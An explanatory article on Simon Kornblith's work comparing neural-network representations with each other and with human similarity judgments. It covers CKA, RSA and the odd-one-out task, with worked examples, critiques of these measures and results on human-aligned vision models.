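# Simon Kornblith on model–human representational similarity and AI alignment

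## Who is Simon Kornblith, and what has he said in public about comparing networks with people?

Simon Kornblith is a machine-learning researcher at the AI company Anthropic who began his career as a neuroscientist. Much of his published work concerns artificial neural networks, the layered programs behind modern image recognition and chatbots, particularly how they encode images and other inputs as numbers. He and his co-authors have compared these encodings between different networks, and between networks and people. The comparisons with people mostly concern vision. A typical question is whether a network that classifies photographs well also represents a cat as more similar to a dog than to a candelabra, as a person would.

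Researchers call this sort of agreement "alignment", a word better known for its meaning in AI safety. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a position paper with Kornblith among its 33 authors, describes representational alignment as the degree to which two systems, such as a network and a person, represent the same things in similar ways. Value alignment means that an AI system pursues what people want or ought to want. Anthropic uses the word in this sense on its *Alignment* page, which gives the company's Alignment team the job of keeping future models helpful, honest and harmless. In the titles of Kornblith's talks and papers on human similarity judgments, "alignment" means representational alignment.

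### Career

Kornblith studied engineering and the history and philosophy of science at Caltech from 2006 to 2010, and worked there in the laboratories of the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Doris Tsao. He completed a doctorate at MIT in 2017 under Earl Miller, studying how the brain holds several items in working memory at once. For nearly all of that time, according to Kornblith's *Curriculum Vitae*, he was also a senior developer of Zotero, a reference manager. He joined Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, as a resident in July 2017 and became a senior research scientist in 2021. He moved to Google DeepMind in May 2023 and to Anthropic that September. He is also an associate fellow of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). According to CIFAR's undated biography, *Simon Kornblith*, he works in Anthropic's pretraining department, which handles the first and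 largest stage of a model's training, and leads a team developing new architectures and algorithms for the company's language model, Claude.

The biography also gives a scientific reason for the change of field. It says Kornblith sees understanding artificial networks as a necessary foundation for understanding the brain. Artificial networks can be studied without the difficulties of biological experiments, yet nobody has explained well how they produce intelligent behaviour. The brain is a harder case, so it is unlikely to be explained first. A more recent idea in the biography is that language models have become good enough at coding and research to serve as analytical tools themselves. The text is in the third person, so the wording may not be his.

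His papers are only an indirect guide to his own opinions, because he makes the claims in them jointly with his co-authors. ML Anthology's *Kornblith, Simon* page lists 42 machine-learning publications, all co-authored, and his role in them varies. He was first author of the 2019 paper that proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) as a way of comparing networks, and last author, usually the senior position in this field, of the main study comparing vision models with human judgments. He was one of dozens of co-authors on the position paper.

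### The public record

What he has said under his own name alone makes a much shorter list:

- 2019: *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), a contributed talk at a workshop of ICLR, a large annual machine-learning conference.
- 6 December 2020: a ninety-minute interview on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, under the title *Simon Kornblith / GoogleAI* (2020), as Podknife lists it.
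- 19 July 2021: *Understanding neural networks from a representational perspective* (2021), a guest lecture for the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences.
- February 2023: *On Alignment Between Human and Neural Network Visual Representations*, a seminar at the University of Bristol.
- December 2023: *Local and global structure in neural network representations* (2023), an invited talk at a workshop of NeurIPS, another of the field's main conferences.
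- 11 May 2024: an invited talk at Re-Align's *ICLR 2024 Workshop on Representational Alignment* (2024) in Vienna, and a seat on the workshop's *Morning Panel* (2024) with Sarah Harvey and Jenelle Feather. Bradley Love moderated, and the topic was the "what, why and how of measuring representational alignment".

Kornblith may also have given a talk in the Vienna programme, *Confronting the challenges of comparing human and machine cognition*, about comparing humans and machines through their representations. The subject is close to his own, but ICLR's listing has an abstract and no speaker's name, so the attribution is probable at best.

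Nearly everything Kornblith has said in print about comparing networks with people is in titles and abstracts. The conferences list videos of the December 2023 talk and the 2024 panel, and the podcast spends about seven minutes on neuroscience and machine learning, then ten on similarity analysis, but none of the three seems to have a public transcript. No talk, interview or essay of his from 2025 or 2026 seems to be public either. The most recent sources are two joint papers from 2025 and the CIFAR biography.

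That gap matters because his job changed in the meantime. His talks before 2024 date from his years at Google or shortly after, and the evidence on human judgments behind them comes from vision models. It is unknown whether he thinks those results carry over to the language models he now works on, or how he thinks representational alignment bears on value alignment. The Re-Align organisers put the second question to the workshop, and he may have answered it there. But none of the abstracts under his name mentions human values or the risks of AI, and his post in a pretraining department is no evidence of an opinion either way.

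### How to compare a network with a person

When a network processes a photograph, each layer produces a vector, a list of numbers that is that layer's representation of the photograph. In a working vision model, this vector has hundreds or thousands of entries, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions.

Two such lists are hard to compare directly because the seventh number in one network's list may have nothing to do with the seventh in another's. A person provides no list at all. Researchers instead compare how close together or far apart each system places different images.

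A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To compute it, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products (the total is the "dot product") and divide by the lengths of the two vectors:

cosine similarity of x and y = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

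The odd-one-out task turns these scores into a choice. A person or model gets three images and picks the one least like the other two. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, the study with Kornblith as last author, offer cat, dog and candelabra as a set of three with an obvious answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a very small network represents them like this:

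- cat = (3, 4, 0)
- dog = (4, 3, 0)
- candelabra = (0, 3, 4)

Each vector has length 5, since 9 + 16 = 25, so every dot product has to be divided by 5 × 5. The three cosine similarities are then:

- cat and dog: (12 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.96
- cat and candelabra: (0 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.48
- dog and candelabra: (0 + 9 + 0) / 25 = 0.36

Set out as a table, they form a similarity matrix, which gives the similarity of every pair of items as one system represents them:

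| | cat | dog | candelabra |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| dog | 0.96 | 1 | 0.36 |
| candelabra | 0.48 | 0.36 | 1 |

The diagonal holds only each item's similarity to itself. Muttenthaler and colleagues look for the largest number off the diagonal, take that pair as the two that belong together, and count the remaining image as the network's odd one out. Here the pair is cat and dog, and the network's choice is the candelabra. (The network never sees the question. The researchers do the arithmetic on its vectors afterwards.)

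Dividing by the lengths can change which pair counts as most similar. Tripling the candelabra's vector to (0, 9, 12) leaves all three cosines unchanged, because its direction is the same. But the dot product of cat and candelabra rises from 12 to 36, above the 24 for cat and dog, so anyone using dot products would now pair the cat with the candelabra and choose the dog as the odd one out. In practice the two measures differ less than this. Muttenthaler and colleagues preferred cosines because they nearly always gave similar or better agreement with people.

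For the human data, they used about 1.46 million answers that Martin Hebart and colleagues had collected from 5,301 online workers in 2020. The images came from THINGS, a collection covering 1,854 kinds of everyday object. The task suits people well because they don't have to rate how similar a cat and a dog are out of ten. Some people may be unable to give such a number, and two people may use the scale differently. Researchers can instead infer from a person's choices which two images are closer together in that person's mind.

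A network's score is its odd-one-out accuracy, the share of triplets on which its choice matches the human one. Guessing would get a third of them right. A network can't be expected to reach 100%, because people disagree on triplets with no obvious answer, such as knife, table and candelabra. Hebart's group gathered 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets to measure how consistent people were, and put the highest achievable accuracy at about 67%, so a network that scored 60% would be fairly near the maximum.

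Odd-one-out accuracy depends only on which pair scores highest, so the network in the example would have earned the same mark if cat and dog had scored 0.49 instead of 0.96. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, uses the whole table. It compares two systems by correlating their similarity matrices. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe it in terms of distances between items, which are larger when the items are less similar. They recommend it for comparing brains with models, brain activity with behaviour, and one species with another. These comparisons are possible because the table has the same rows and columns whatever system produced it.

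RSA can differ from the odd-one-out score. Suppose a person rates the similarity of cat and dog at 0.9, dog and candelabra at 0.2, and cat and candelabra at 0.1. The person picks the candelabra as the odd one out, as the network does. But the network ranks cat and candelabra second and dog and candelabra third, while the person ranks those two pairs the other way round. A Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders and ignores the sizes of the gaps, is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Here it is only 0.5, even though the network and the person chose the same odd one out.

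Three pairs are far too few for a real analysis. Muttenthaler and colleagues ran RSA on two sets of human data from a different exercise, in which 20 people per study arranged images on a screen, placing similar images closer together. One set had 118 images, which makes 6,903 pairs to rank, and the other had 144, which makes 10,296. They filled in the networks' matrices with Pearson correlations, which are cosine similarities computed after subtracting each vector's average, and then took the Spearman correlation between these matrices and the human ones.

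CKA belongs to the same family. In his 2019 talk, Kornblith presented it as an index of the relationship between two similarity matrices, and he first used it to compare networks with one another.

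## What does a high similarity score show?

A high similarity score shows that two systems arrange the same inputs in a similar way, by one definition of "similar" and for one set of inputs. Two networks can score almost 1 even though one encodes a distinction that the other lacks, or almost 0 even though the same simple classifier works well on both. Kornblith and his co-authors wrote several of the papers that explain how this happens.

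### Which differences should count

Kornblith and three colleagues at Google Brain (Mohammad Norouzi, Honglak Lee and Geoffrey Hinton) began their 2019 paper on CKA by asking which changes to a representation should leave a similarity score unchanged. Shuffling the order of a layer's numbers and rotating the whole cloud of points are both orthogonal transformations. They keep every distance between images the same, so they shouldn't affect the score. Multiplying every number by the same constant shouldn't affect it either.

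The disputed case is the invertible linear transformation, a matrix that may stretch some directions and squash others but that another matrix can undo. There is a decent argument for ignoring these too, because if such a matrix changes a layer's output, an engineer can build its inverse into the next layer's weights and the network will compute exactly what it did before. Maithra Raghu and colleagues argued this way in 2017 for a score based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds weighted sums of the numbers in one representation that correlate with weighted sums in the other.

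Kornblith and his co-authors proved that any similarity score unaffected by invertible linear transformations fails when a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are examples. For example, suppose three images are represented in three dimensions by the invented vectors cat (3, 4, 0), dog (4, 3, 0) and candelabra (0, 3, 4). None of these vectors is a mixture of the other two, so some invertible matrix leaves the cat where it is and swaps the dog with the candelabra. After the swap, the cat has a similarity of 0.96 to the candelabra and only 0.48 to the dog, but the score is the same as for the original representation. The same kind of swap is possible for any number of images, given enough dimensions, and some convolutional networks have more neurons in a layer than there are images in their training set.

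The 2019 paper's second objection to scores that ignore stretching applies to narrow layers too. Such scores discard information about how much the data vary in each direction. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, learns fastest along the directions in which the data vary most, so stretching a direction changes what a network learns. Separately trained networks also tend to be similar in which directions vary most.

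### How CKA works

Let X be a table with one row for each image and one column for each number in a network's representation. Let Y be the same kind of table for another network, and subtract each column's average from its entries (this is the "centering" in the name). Multiplying X by its own transpose, XXᵀ, gives the dot product of every pair of images, which is a similarity matrix. YYᵀ does the same for the other network. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity of these two matrices, with each one read as a single long list of numbers. For dot products it simplifies to:

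linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in the matrix. In its linear form, the index equals the RV coefficient, which dates from 1976. Kornblith and his co-authors also tried a version with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which replaces the dot product with a measure that can give more weight to close neighbours. The two versions gave similar results in most of their experiments.

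Suppose that network X represents four things by two features:

| | animal or vehicle | size |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1 |
| dog | 1 | −1 |
| car | −1 | 1 |
| truck | −1 | −1 |

Network Y has only the animal/vehicle column. Both columns already average zero. Y's column has a dot product of 4 with X's first column and 0 with X's second, so the top of the fraction is 4² + 0² = 16. XᵀX has two 4s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √32, or about 5.66. YᵀY is 4. CKA is therefore 16 / (5.66 × 4) ≈ 0.71.

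Shrinking X's size column to a tenth, so that its entries are 0.1 and −0.1, leaves the top of the fraction at 16 but reduces the norm of XᵀX to √16.0016, or about 4.0002, so CKA rises to 0.99995. A classifier could still read size perfectly from the sign of X's second number, but no classifier could get it from Y. A feature at a tenth of its former scale has a hundredth of the variance, and CKA squares variances, so size now counts for one ten-thousandth as much as the animal/vehicle feature.

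This follows from CKA's design, which gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance. The main evidence that the design is useful is a layer-matching test. Kornblith and his co-authors trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random starting points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and counted a success if both were at the same depth.

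| Method | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| SVCCA (CCA on the larger directions only), better version | 15.1% |
| PWCCA (CCA with more weight on important directions) | 11.1% |
| Plain CCA, better version | 10.6% |

Guessing would succeed about one time in ten, so plain CCA was close to useless here. On Transformers, the architecture behind language models, all the methods passed, and one version of CCA was among the best.

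The test is good evidence that CKA can find corresponding layers, but it doesn't show how alike two layers with a score of 0.8 are. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) complains that CKA's values have no intuitive meaning. The 2019 paper calls measuring similarity "an ill-defined problem", because it is unclear which aspects of a representation should count. Even so, the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) ranks CKA among the most widely used measures. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) still relies on the linear version, but cautions that a high score shows similar geometry and doesn't prove that one layer merely copies another.

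CKA is also a poor measure of distance. If X's size column is restored to full scale and a third network, Z, has only the size column, CKA is 0.71 between X and Y, 0.71 between X and Z, and 0 between Y and Z. Subtracting each score from 1 gives distances of 0.29, 0.29 and 1. These violate the triangle inequality, because the distance from Y to Z is greater than the sum of the other two. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, noted that measures based on CKA, RSA and CCA can all violate it, which causes problems when clustering networks. For CCA, they used the angle whose cosine is the score. Doing the same here gives 45°, 45° and 90°, which satisfy the inequality.

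Their general recipe is to choose a set of permitted transformations, find the one that brings Y closest to X, and measure the distance that remains:

d(X, Y) = the smallest value of ‖X − YT‖ over all permitted T

A measure that permits only shuffles is strict, because each neuron must match one in the other network. Permitting all rotations and reflections gives the Procrustes distance, an older measure that critics of CKA often prefer. The permitted transformations must preserve lengths, though researchers can rescale the data beforehand to discount stretching. The framework gives true distances, but researchers must still choose which transformations to permit. Williams and colleagues used these distances on a database of 432,000 networks and on recordings from mouse visual cortex.

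### A few images, or the wrong images

Two of the more awkward findings about CKA come from papers that Kornblith co-wrote. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), Thao Nguyen, Maithra Raghu and Kornblith used CKA to compare the layers within single networks. In very wide or deep networks, they found long runs of neighbouring layers that CKA scored as nearly identical. This pattern, which they called the block structure, seemed to show that much of the network was doing nothing new.

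*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced the blocks to a small group of images. These images produced far larger activations than the rest and so dominated the direction of greatest variance. In one network they all had blue backgrounds, while in an identical network with a different random start they had white ones. Plain blue rectangles produced even larger activations in the first network than the photographs had. When the researchers left out the most dominant 10% of images, the blocks disappeared in all three training runs they examined, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough.

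The CKA scores reflected one large direction that the layers did share, but a reader who took them to describe all the images would have been misled about at least nine in ten. The researchers also trained networks with a penalty on the largest direction, which removed the blocks without hurting accuracy. They were cautious about what this implies, because a change in training can affect performance in other ways too. They studied large networks trained on small image collections and left language models to later work.

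The choice of images matters even without such outliers. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Kornblith and colleagues (2024) calculated CKA for every pair among 64 vision models on each of 23 datasets, ranging from everyday photographs to medical scans. They then tested whether the pairs that were most similar on one dataset were also most similar on another. The correlation between datasets averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124.

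The paper's conclusion that pairwise similarities "rarely transfer" between datasets is fair for the scores themselves but a little strong for the ordering of pairs, which was preserved fairly well, with a correlation of 0.756. The training objective made the most difference. Relative similarities were most consistent among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels. They were least consistent in comparisons involving models trained to classify, especially when the other model was trained on images and text together. Aircraft photographs and medical images gave orderings unlike those from most other datasets.

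Ciernik and colleagues also checked whether models with similar representations perform similarly. They mostly did on datasets confined to one kind of thing, such as flowers. But on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations. So a low similarity score doesn't mean that either model is bad at the task.

### The outside critics

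Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, tried to change the CKA score without changing what the network does. They copied a representation and moved some of the copy's points a long way in one direction. They proved that CKA between the original and the copy falls towards a limit as the distance grows. The main factor in that limit is ρ / (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of points in the smaller of the two groups, moved and unmoved. For a single image among 10,000, this factor is about 0.0001. Moving one image can therefore make two otherwise identical representations look unrelated, though in their experiment it had to move very far.

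They could also move a whole class of images without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to almost zero, even though the same linear classifier sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy. Then they retrained a network to produce whatever CKA scores they wanted while keeping its outputs the same. They made the grid of scores between layers resemble a Christmas tree, a carrot and a goblin. The network's accuracy was 85.9% at first, 85.5% after they raised the similarity between all layers, and 85.4% after they lowered it.

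Davari and colleagues wrote that they did not mean to cast doubt on CKA or on recent work that uses it, and some of their manipulations may seldom occur in practice. But the dominant images in the 2022 paper arose from ordinary training, so a few points can have too much influence even when nobody has manipulated the model. The warning matters most for models that someone else trained by unknown methods.

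Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed that a similarity measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do, and only to those. They deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, starting with those of least variance, and tracked how well a simple classifier could tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the remaining directions. They called a change detectable once it exceeded the usual difference between two separately trained copies of BERT.

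CKA did not register a change until 97% of the directions had been deleted. By then the classifier's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The Procrustes distance registered a change when about 85% had been deleted and accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA when about 55% had been deleted and accuracy was 75%. This is the same effect as in the shrunken size column, but in a real model. PWCCA had the opposite fault. It put the seventh layers of two copies of BERT further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer in its own copy. CKA tracked changes in accuracy from layer to layer in BERT best of the three, so the study is better evidence against relying on CKA alone than against using it.

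Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024) were puzzled that networks could get high RSA scores against the visual cortex yet fail to reproduce most findings from psychological experiments on vision. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, they used simulations to show that systems that classify objects differently can easily get high RSA scores. The choice of images can cause this. If every animal in a set stands on grass and every vehicle on tarmac, a system that sorts by shape and one that sorts by background will produce much the same similarity matrix. Dujmovic and colleagues want researchers to manipulate the images on theoretical grounds, for instance by putting an animal on tarmac.

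The most recent of these criticisms concerns linear probing, in which researchers fit a linear transformation to a network's representations before comparing them with human data. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025), Itamar Avitan and Tal Golan tested whether the best-fitting model is the right one. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.2 million human odd-one-out choices, as CCN's *Representational Alignment* (2025) programme describes. They then used one fitted model to generate artificial choices, so that they knew the true source, and compared all 20 models again. Even with millions of trials, the model that had generated the choices fitted them best less than 80% of the time.

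With 20 candidates, guessing would be right 5% of the time, so probing does carry information. But it picked the wrong model at least one time in five, even though the true model was always among the candidates, which isn't guaranteed with real people. These errors occur because a flexible enough transformation can make the wrong representation fit, a problem related to the one in the 2019 theorem. Avitan and Golan tested only the odd-one-out task, which is also the basis for much of the evidence on human-like vision models in papers Kornblith co-wrote.

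### Does it help to use several methods?

The 2024 Re-Align talk that may have been Kornblith's suggested a way to resolve these disagreements. Its abstract in ICLR's listing calls the comparison of human and machine intelligence "ill-defined", the word he and his co-authors used in 2019, which hints at but doesn't confirm that the talk was his.

The speaker argues for comparing representations directly because judging AI systems by their outputs can mislead. Direct comparison works for a wide range of tasks, and memorized training data can't easily skew the results. But nobody is quite sure what it means for two high-dimensional representations to be similar, and different definitions can lead to different conclusions. The speaker therefore developed many techniques and looked for conclusions on which they converge.

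The point about memorization is reasonable, since a model that has seen the answers to a test can repeat them without organising the subject as a person would. But there is some evidence against it. Davari and colleagues trained one network to classify images and another to memorize random labels for the same images. CKA between their early layers was fairly high, although the features in those layers looked very different and weren't equally useful.

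Convergence is a harder matter. If each method makes its own mistakes, agreement between them is good evidence, since they are unlikely all to go wrong in the same direction. If they share a flaw, they will agree whether or not the conclusion is true. The four-item example shows how easily this happens. With the size column at a tenth of its scale, linear CKA is 0.99995, a linear regression from Y accounts for 99% of the variance in X, CCA gives a perfect 1, and the squared Procrustes distance is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 2. By all four measures the networks are practically the same, and all four miss the size feature. RSA does better, at 0.87, if it compares rank orders of distances, because a rank order registers even a tiny difference. (That is a drawback when the tiny differences are noise.)

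Similar cases occur in real networks. Ciernik and colleagues found that linear CKA, RBF CKA and RSA agreed closely about which models were alike, and that all three gave scores that varied with the dataset. Nguyen and colleagues found that every kernel they tried was sensitive to the dominant images. In their hardest tests, Ding and colleagues checked whether differences between representations could predict which models would cope with unfamiliar data, such as sentences with tricky numbers or corrupted photographs. No measure did well. On the corrupted photographs, the rank correlations were 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA, so a researcher who found that the two measures agreed would have learned almost nothing about which models would cope.

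Disagreement between measures is no easier to interpret. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?*, suggested that different measures of alignment with human perception may capture fundamentally different things. If so, there may be no single conclusion for them to agree on. Researchers also can't just pick the best measure. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a benchmark of more than 20 measures against networks' behaviour found that none was consistently best. Yiqing Bo and colleagues got a clearer result for vision in a smaller comparison of eight measures, presented at the 2025 CCN conference. Procrustes and linear CKA tracked behaviour well, while linear predictivity, a regression method common in neuroscience, tracked it only moderately.

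The remedy in the talk works only if the techniques provide different kinds of evidence. Three ways of correlating similarity matrices over the same photographs provide only one kind. Changing the photographs or experimenting on the network adds more. In the 2019 paper, for example, CKA indicated that over half the layers in a very deep network were much like the last one, so Kornblith and his co-authors trained a separate classifier on each layer. Accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which confirmed that the later layers added little. Leaving out the dominant images was a similar check, and it showed that the obvious reading of the blocks was wrong.

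Some behavioural tests can miss differences between networks' representations. In *Adaptive, degenerate, and yet comparable?*, a keynote and tutorial at CCN, Grant, Braun and colleagues (2026) argued from the theory of simple networks that networks can do the same thing with different representations, or different things with the same ones. In one of their exercises, three networks solve the same task with different internal geometries. Ordinary performance on the task doesn't distinguish them, but their behaviour after training with part of the data held back can.

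## How human-like are vision models, and does making them more so help?

The best vision models come fairly close to people on the odd-one-out task, but only after researchers reweight their representations. Networks that classify photographs better are hardly more human-like. Making the representations more human-like often helps a network learn from a few examples or handle unfamiliar photographs, but it can also make the network much worse, depending on the method and on which human judgments it uses.

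### Are better classifiers more human-like?

In their 2022 study with Kornblith, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on ImageNet was barely related to its agreement with people, with a correlation of only 0.099. ImageNet accuracy did predict success well on triplets they built from the broad categories of CIFAR-100, another set of labelled photographs, so the format of the task didn't cause the weak correlation. The better classifiers had learned to group images by label without getting much closer to the way people group them.

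To find out what matters, the researchers compared models that differed in only one respect. Networks with the same architecture but different training objectives (the quantities that training tries to improve) varied a lot in their agreement with people. Networks with the same objective but different architectures showed about the same agreement, although their ImageNet accuracy varied widely. Adding parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, made no difference. The objective mattered even among self-supervised models. SimCLR and MoCo-v2, which learn partly by pushing the representations of different images apart, agreed with people more than three other self-supervised models that don't, though those three were better classifiers.

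Training data mattered too, most clearly after a linear transformation. The researchers fitted a matrix to human answers about some of the objects and tested it on the rest. The models trained on images with captions, and one trained on a huge collection of labelled photographs, then scored between 60% and 61.5%. These scores are below the 67% ceiling and the score of about 64% for a statistical model fitted directly to the human choices. A matrix can only reweight and mix what is already in a representation, so much of the human structure must have been there with too little weight. The same matrices also raised agreement with the people who had arranged images on a screen, whose answers were not used in the fitting. Animals and food were easy to recover, but sports equipment and royal objects were much harder.

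The models trained on captioned images were almost equally human-like, even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore suspected that more data would not close the gap with humans and that training might need another form of supervision. Avitan and Golan's warning about flexible probes applies to fine rankings among these models, but hardly to the plateau they all share. The evidence that model size doesn't help is good for ImageNet classifiers, but the evidence on data size is weaker because it comes from a handful of models that also differ in other ways.

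### Similar categories from different features

Kornblith presented these results in his Bristol talk. In the abstract, he also said he would speculate on why brains and networks might learn similar "semantic spaces" (arrangements of things by kind) while relying on different features of the image, but he didn't give his answer there.

He had already studied one difference between the features that networks and people use. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify images by texture, while people use shape, so a network is likely to label a knife with an elephant's skin an elephant. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) traced this mainly to the training images. They measured "shape bias", the percentage of answers that matched the shape, out of all those that matched either the shape or the texture. A standard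 network scored 19.5%. Distorting the colours of the training images, adding blur and noise, cropping less severely and training for longer raised this to 62.2%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

The networks could learn to recognize shapes. When shown a large letter made up of small copies of another letter, they learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

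One plausible answer to the Bristol question is that texture and shape usually go together. Dogs have both fur and a dog's outline, so a system that relies on either cue will put most dogs near other dogs. Systems that rely on different cues should group images differently when those cues conflict, and sometimes they do. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people choose the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models choose the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture.

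### Could scale close the gap anyway?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their objectives and whether they learn from images or text. They argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for only a few, and that larger networks are more likely to find those that work for many. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. The better a language model predicted text, the more its arrangement of captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the matching pictures.

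Huh and colleagues measured resemblance by the share of each item's nearest neighbours that two models have in common. If two models agree on 3 of each item's 10 nearest neighbours, they score 0.3. The scores between language and vision models rose to only 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers left open whether the remaining gap was noise or real disagreement.

This doesn't directly contradict the 2022 study, because Huh and colleagues mostly compared models with one another, and networks could converge on an arrangement that isn't the human one. But the convergence itself is now disputed. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that the original test of images against text used only 1,024 pairs. With more data, the score falls sharply unless researchers also count more neighbours, which suggests that the models share broad groupings but not fine detail.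 *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected the scores by comparing them with those for randomly paired inputs. The trend with model size then largely disappeared for CKA but survived for local neighbourhoods.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) disputes part of both results. The CKA trend keeps its direction with the original study's preprocessing, so convergence in overall geometry remains an open question. Some of the collapse follows from the measure itself, since every item has closer neighbours in a larger collection. The link with ability also depends on the measure, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that better models look more alike only on the nearest-neighbour score. Kornblith co-authored *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, which tested whether the apparent convergence depends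 on the choice of images.

Comparisons with people are more to the point, and they are mixed:

- Several studies gave triplets to language models and found that larger models, and those with more diverse training data, agreed with people more, according to *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025).
- On photographs of rocks, larger models also tended to match human ratings better, with notable exceptions, in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025).
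- Across 491 vision models, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, found that extra depth raised agreement in one family of networks and not in a closely related one.
- For judgments of how badly an image is distorted, larger models and longer training reduced agreement, in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025).

So size matters more in general than it did among ImageNet classifiers. But larger models are often also trained on more varied data and with different objectives. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports that in studies that control for these differences, data and objective often matter more than architecture or scale.

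### Do human-like models learn better?

Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared their 491 models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. The five models that agreed with people most were the best at few-shot learning, but the five that agreed least did better than the five in the middle. The two researchers had predicted this U shape by treating learning as communication over a noisy line. A teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "is it closer to a cat than to a car?", and the student's own representation reverses some share ε of the answers. The useful information in each answer, in bits, is:

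capacity = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂ (1 − ε)

This is about 0.53 when ε = 0.1 and zero when ε = 0.5. It is about 0.53 again when ε = 0.9, because a student who knows that nine in ten answers are reversed can flip every answer, leaving only one in ten reversed.

The theory explains the left side of the U only if the least human-like models disagree with people more than half the time. A model whose representations were unrelated to human ones would agree with people half the time, which would put it at the bottom of the U. The data still show the pattern, which accounts for about 20% of the variation in learning from one example per class. The pattern was weaker on pictures of clothing and weaker still on handwritten digits, which look least like the images in the human judgments.

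These are correlations among existing models, so something else could explain both the agreement and the learning. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, changed the representations themselves. Kornblith was again last author. The simplest method, which they call naive, is to fit a matrix to the human choices. It turns the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities. For a cat, a dog and a candelabra with similarities of 0.96, 0.48 and 0.36, the probability that the cat and the dog belong together is:

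e^0.96 / (e^0.96 + e^0.48 + e^0.36) ≈ 0.46

Training adjusts the matrix to raise the probability of the pairs that people chose. But the triplets consist of random objects, so the answers mostly reflect broad categories, and training does not penalise the matrix for losing the difference between a spaniel and a terrier. After naive alignment, only 12.2% of ImageNet images kept the same nearest neighbour.

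The "gLocal" method, short for global and local, adds a second loss that protects the neighbours:

total loss = (1 − α) × human loss + α × neighbour loss + penalty

For each image, the neighbour loss turns its similarities to all the other images into probabilities, before and after the transformation, and punishes changes. Close neighbours have the highest probabilities, so they count most. The number α sets the balance between the two aims, and the penalty discourages the matrix from doing much more than rescaling everything. With gLocal, 76.3% of images kept their nearest neighbour. These are the results for CLIP ViT-L/14 (WIT), a model that learned to match pictures with captions:

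| | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out agreement with people | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Average few-shot accuracy | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| Average anomaly-detection score | 90.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |

The naive and gLocal versions agree with people equally well, but the gLocal version is 22 points better at few-shot learning. Agreement with people therefore can't be enough on its own to make a representation useful for few-shot learning. Naive alignment did help this model detect anomalies (images that don't belong to a given class), so whether it does harm depends on the task.

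gLocal helped most when a model had to recognise a broad category from examples of only some of its members. On one such test, accuracy rose from 65.3% to 71.9%. Accuracy rose by less than a percentage point on the 100 narrower classes of CIFAR-100, and fell slightly for two CLIP models with other training data. This makes sense because the human judgments mostly contain information about broad categories.

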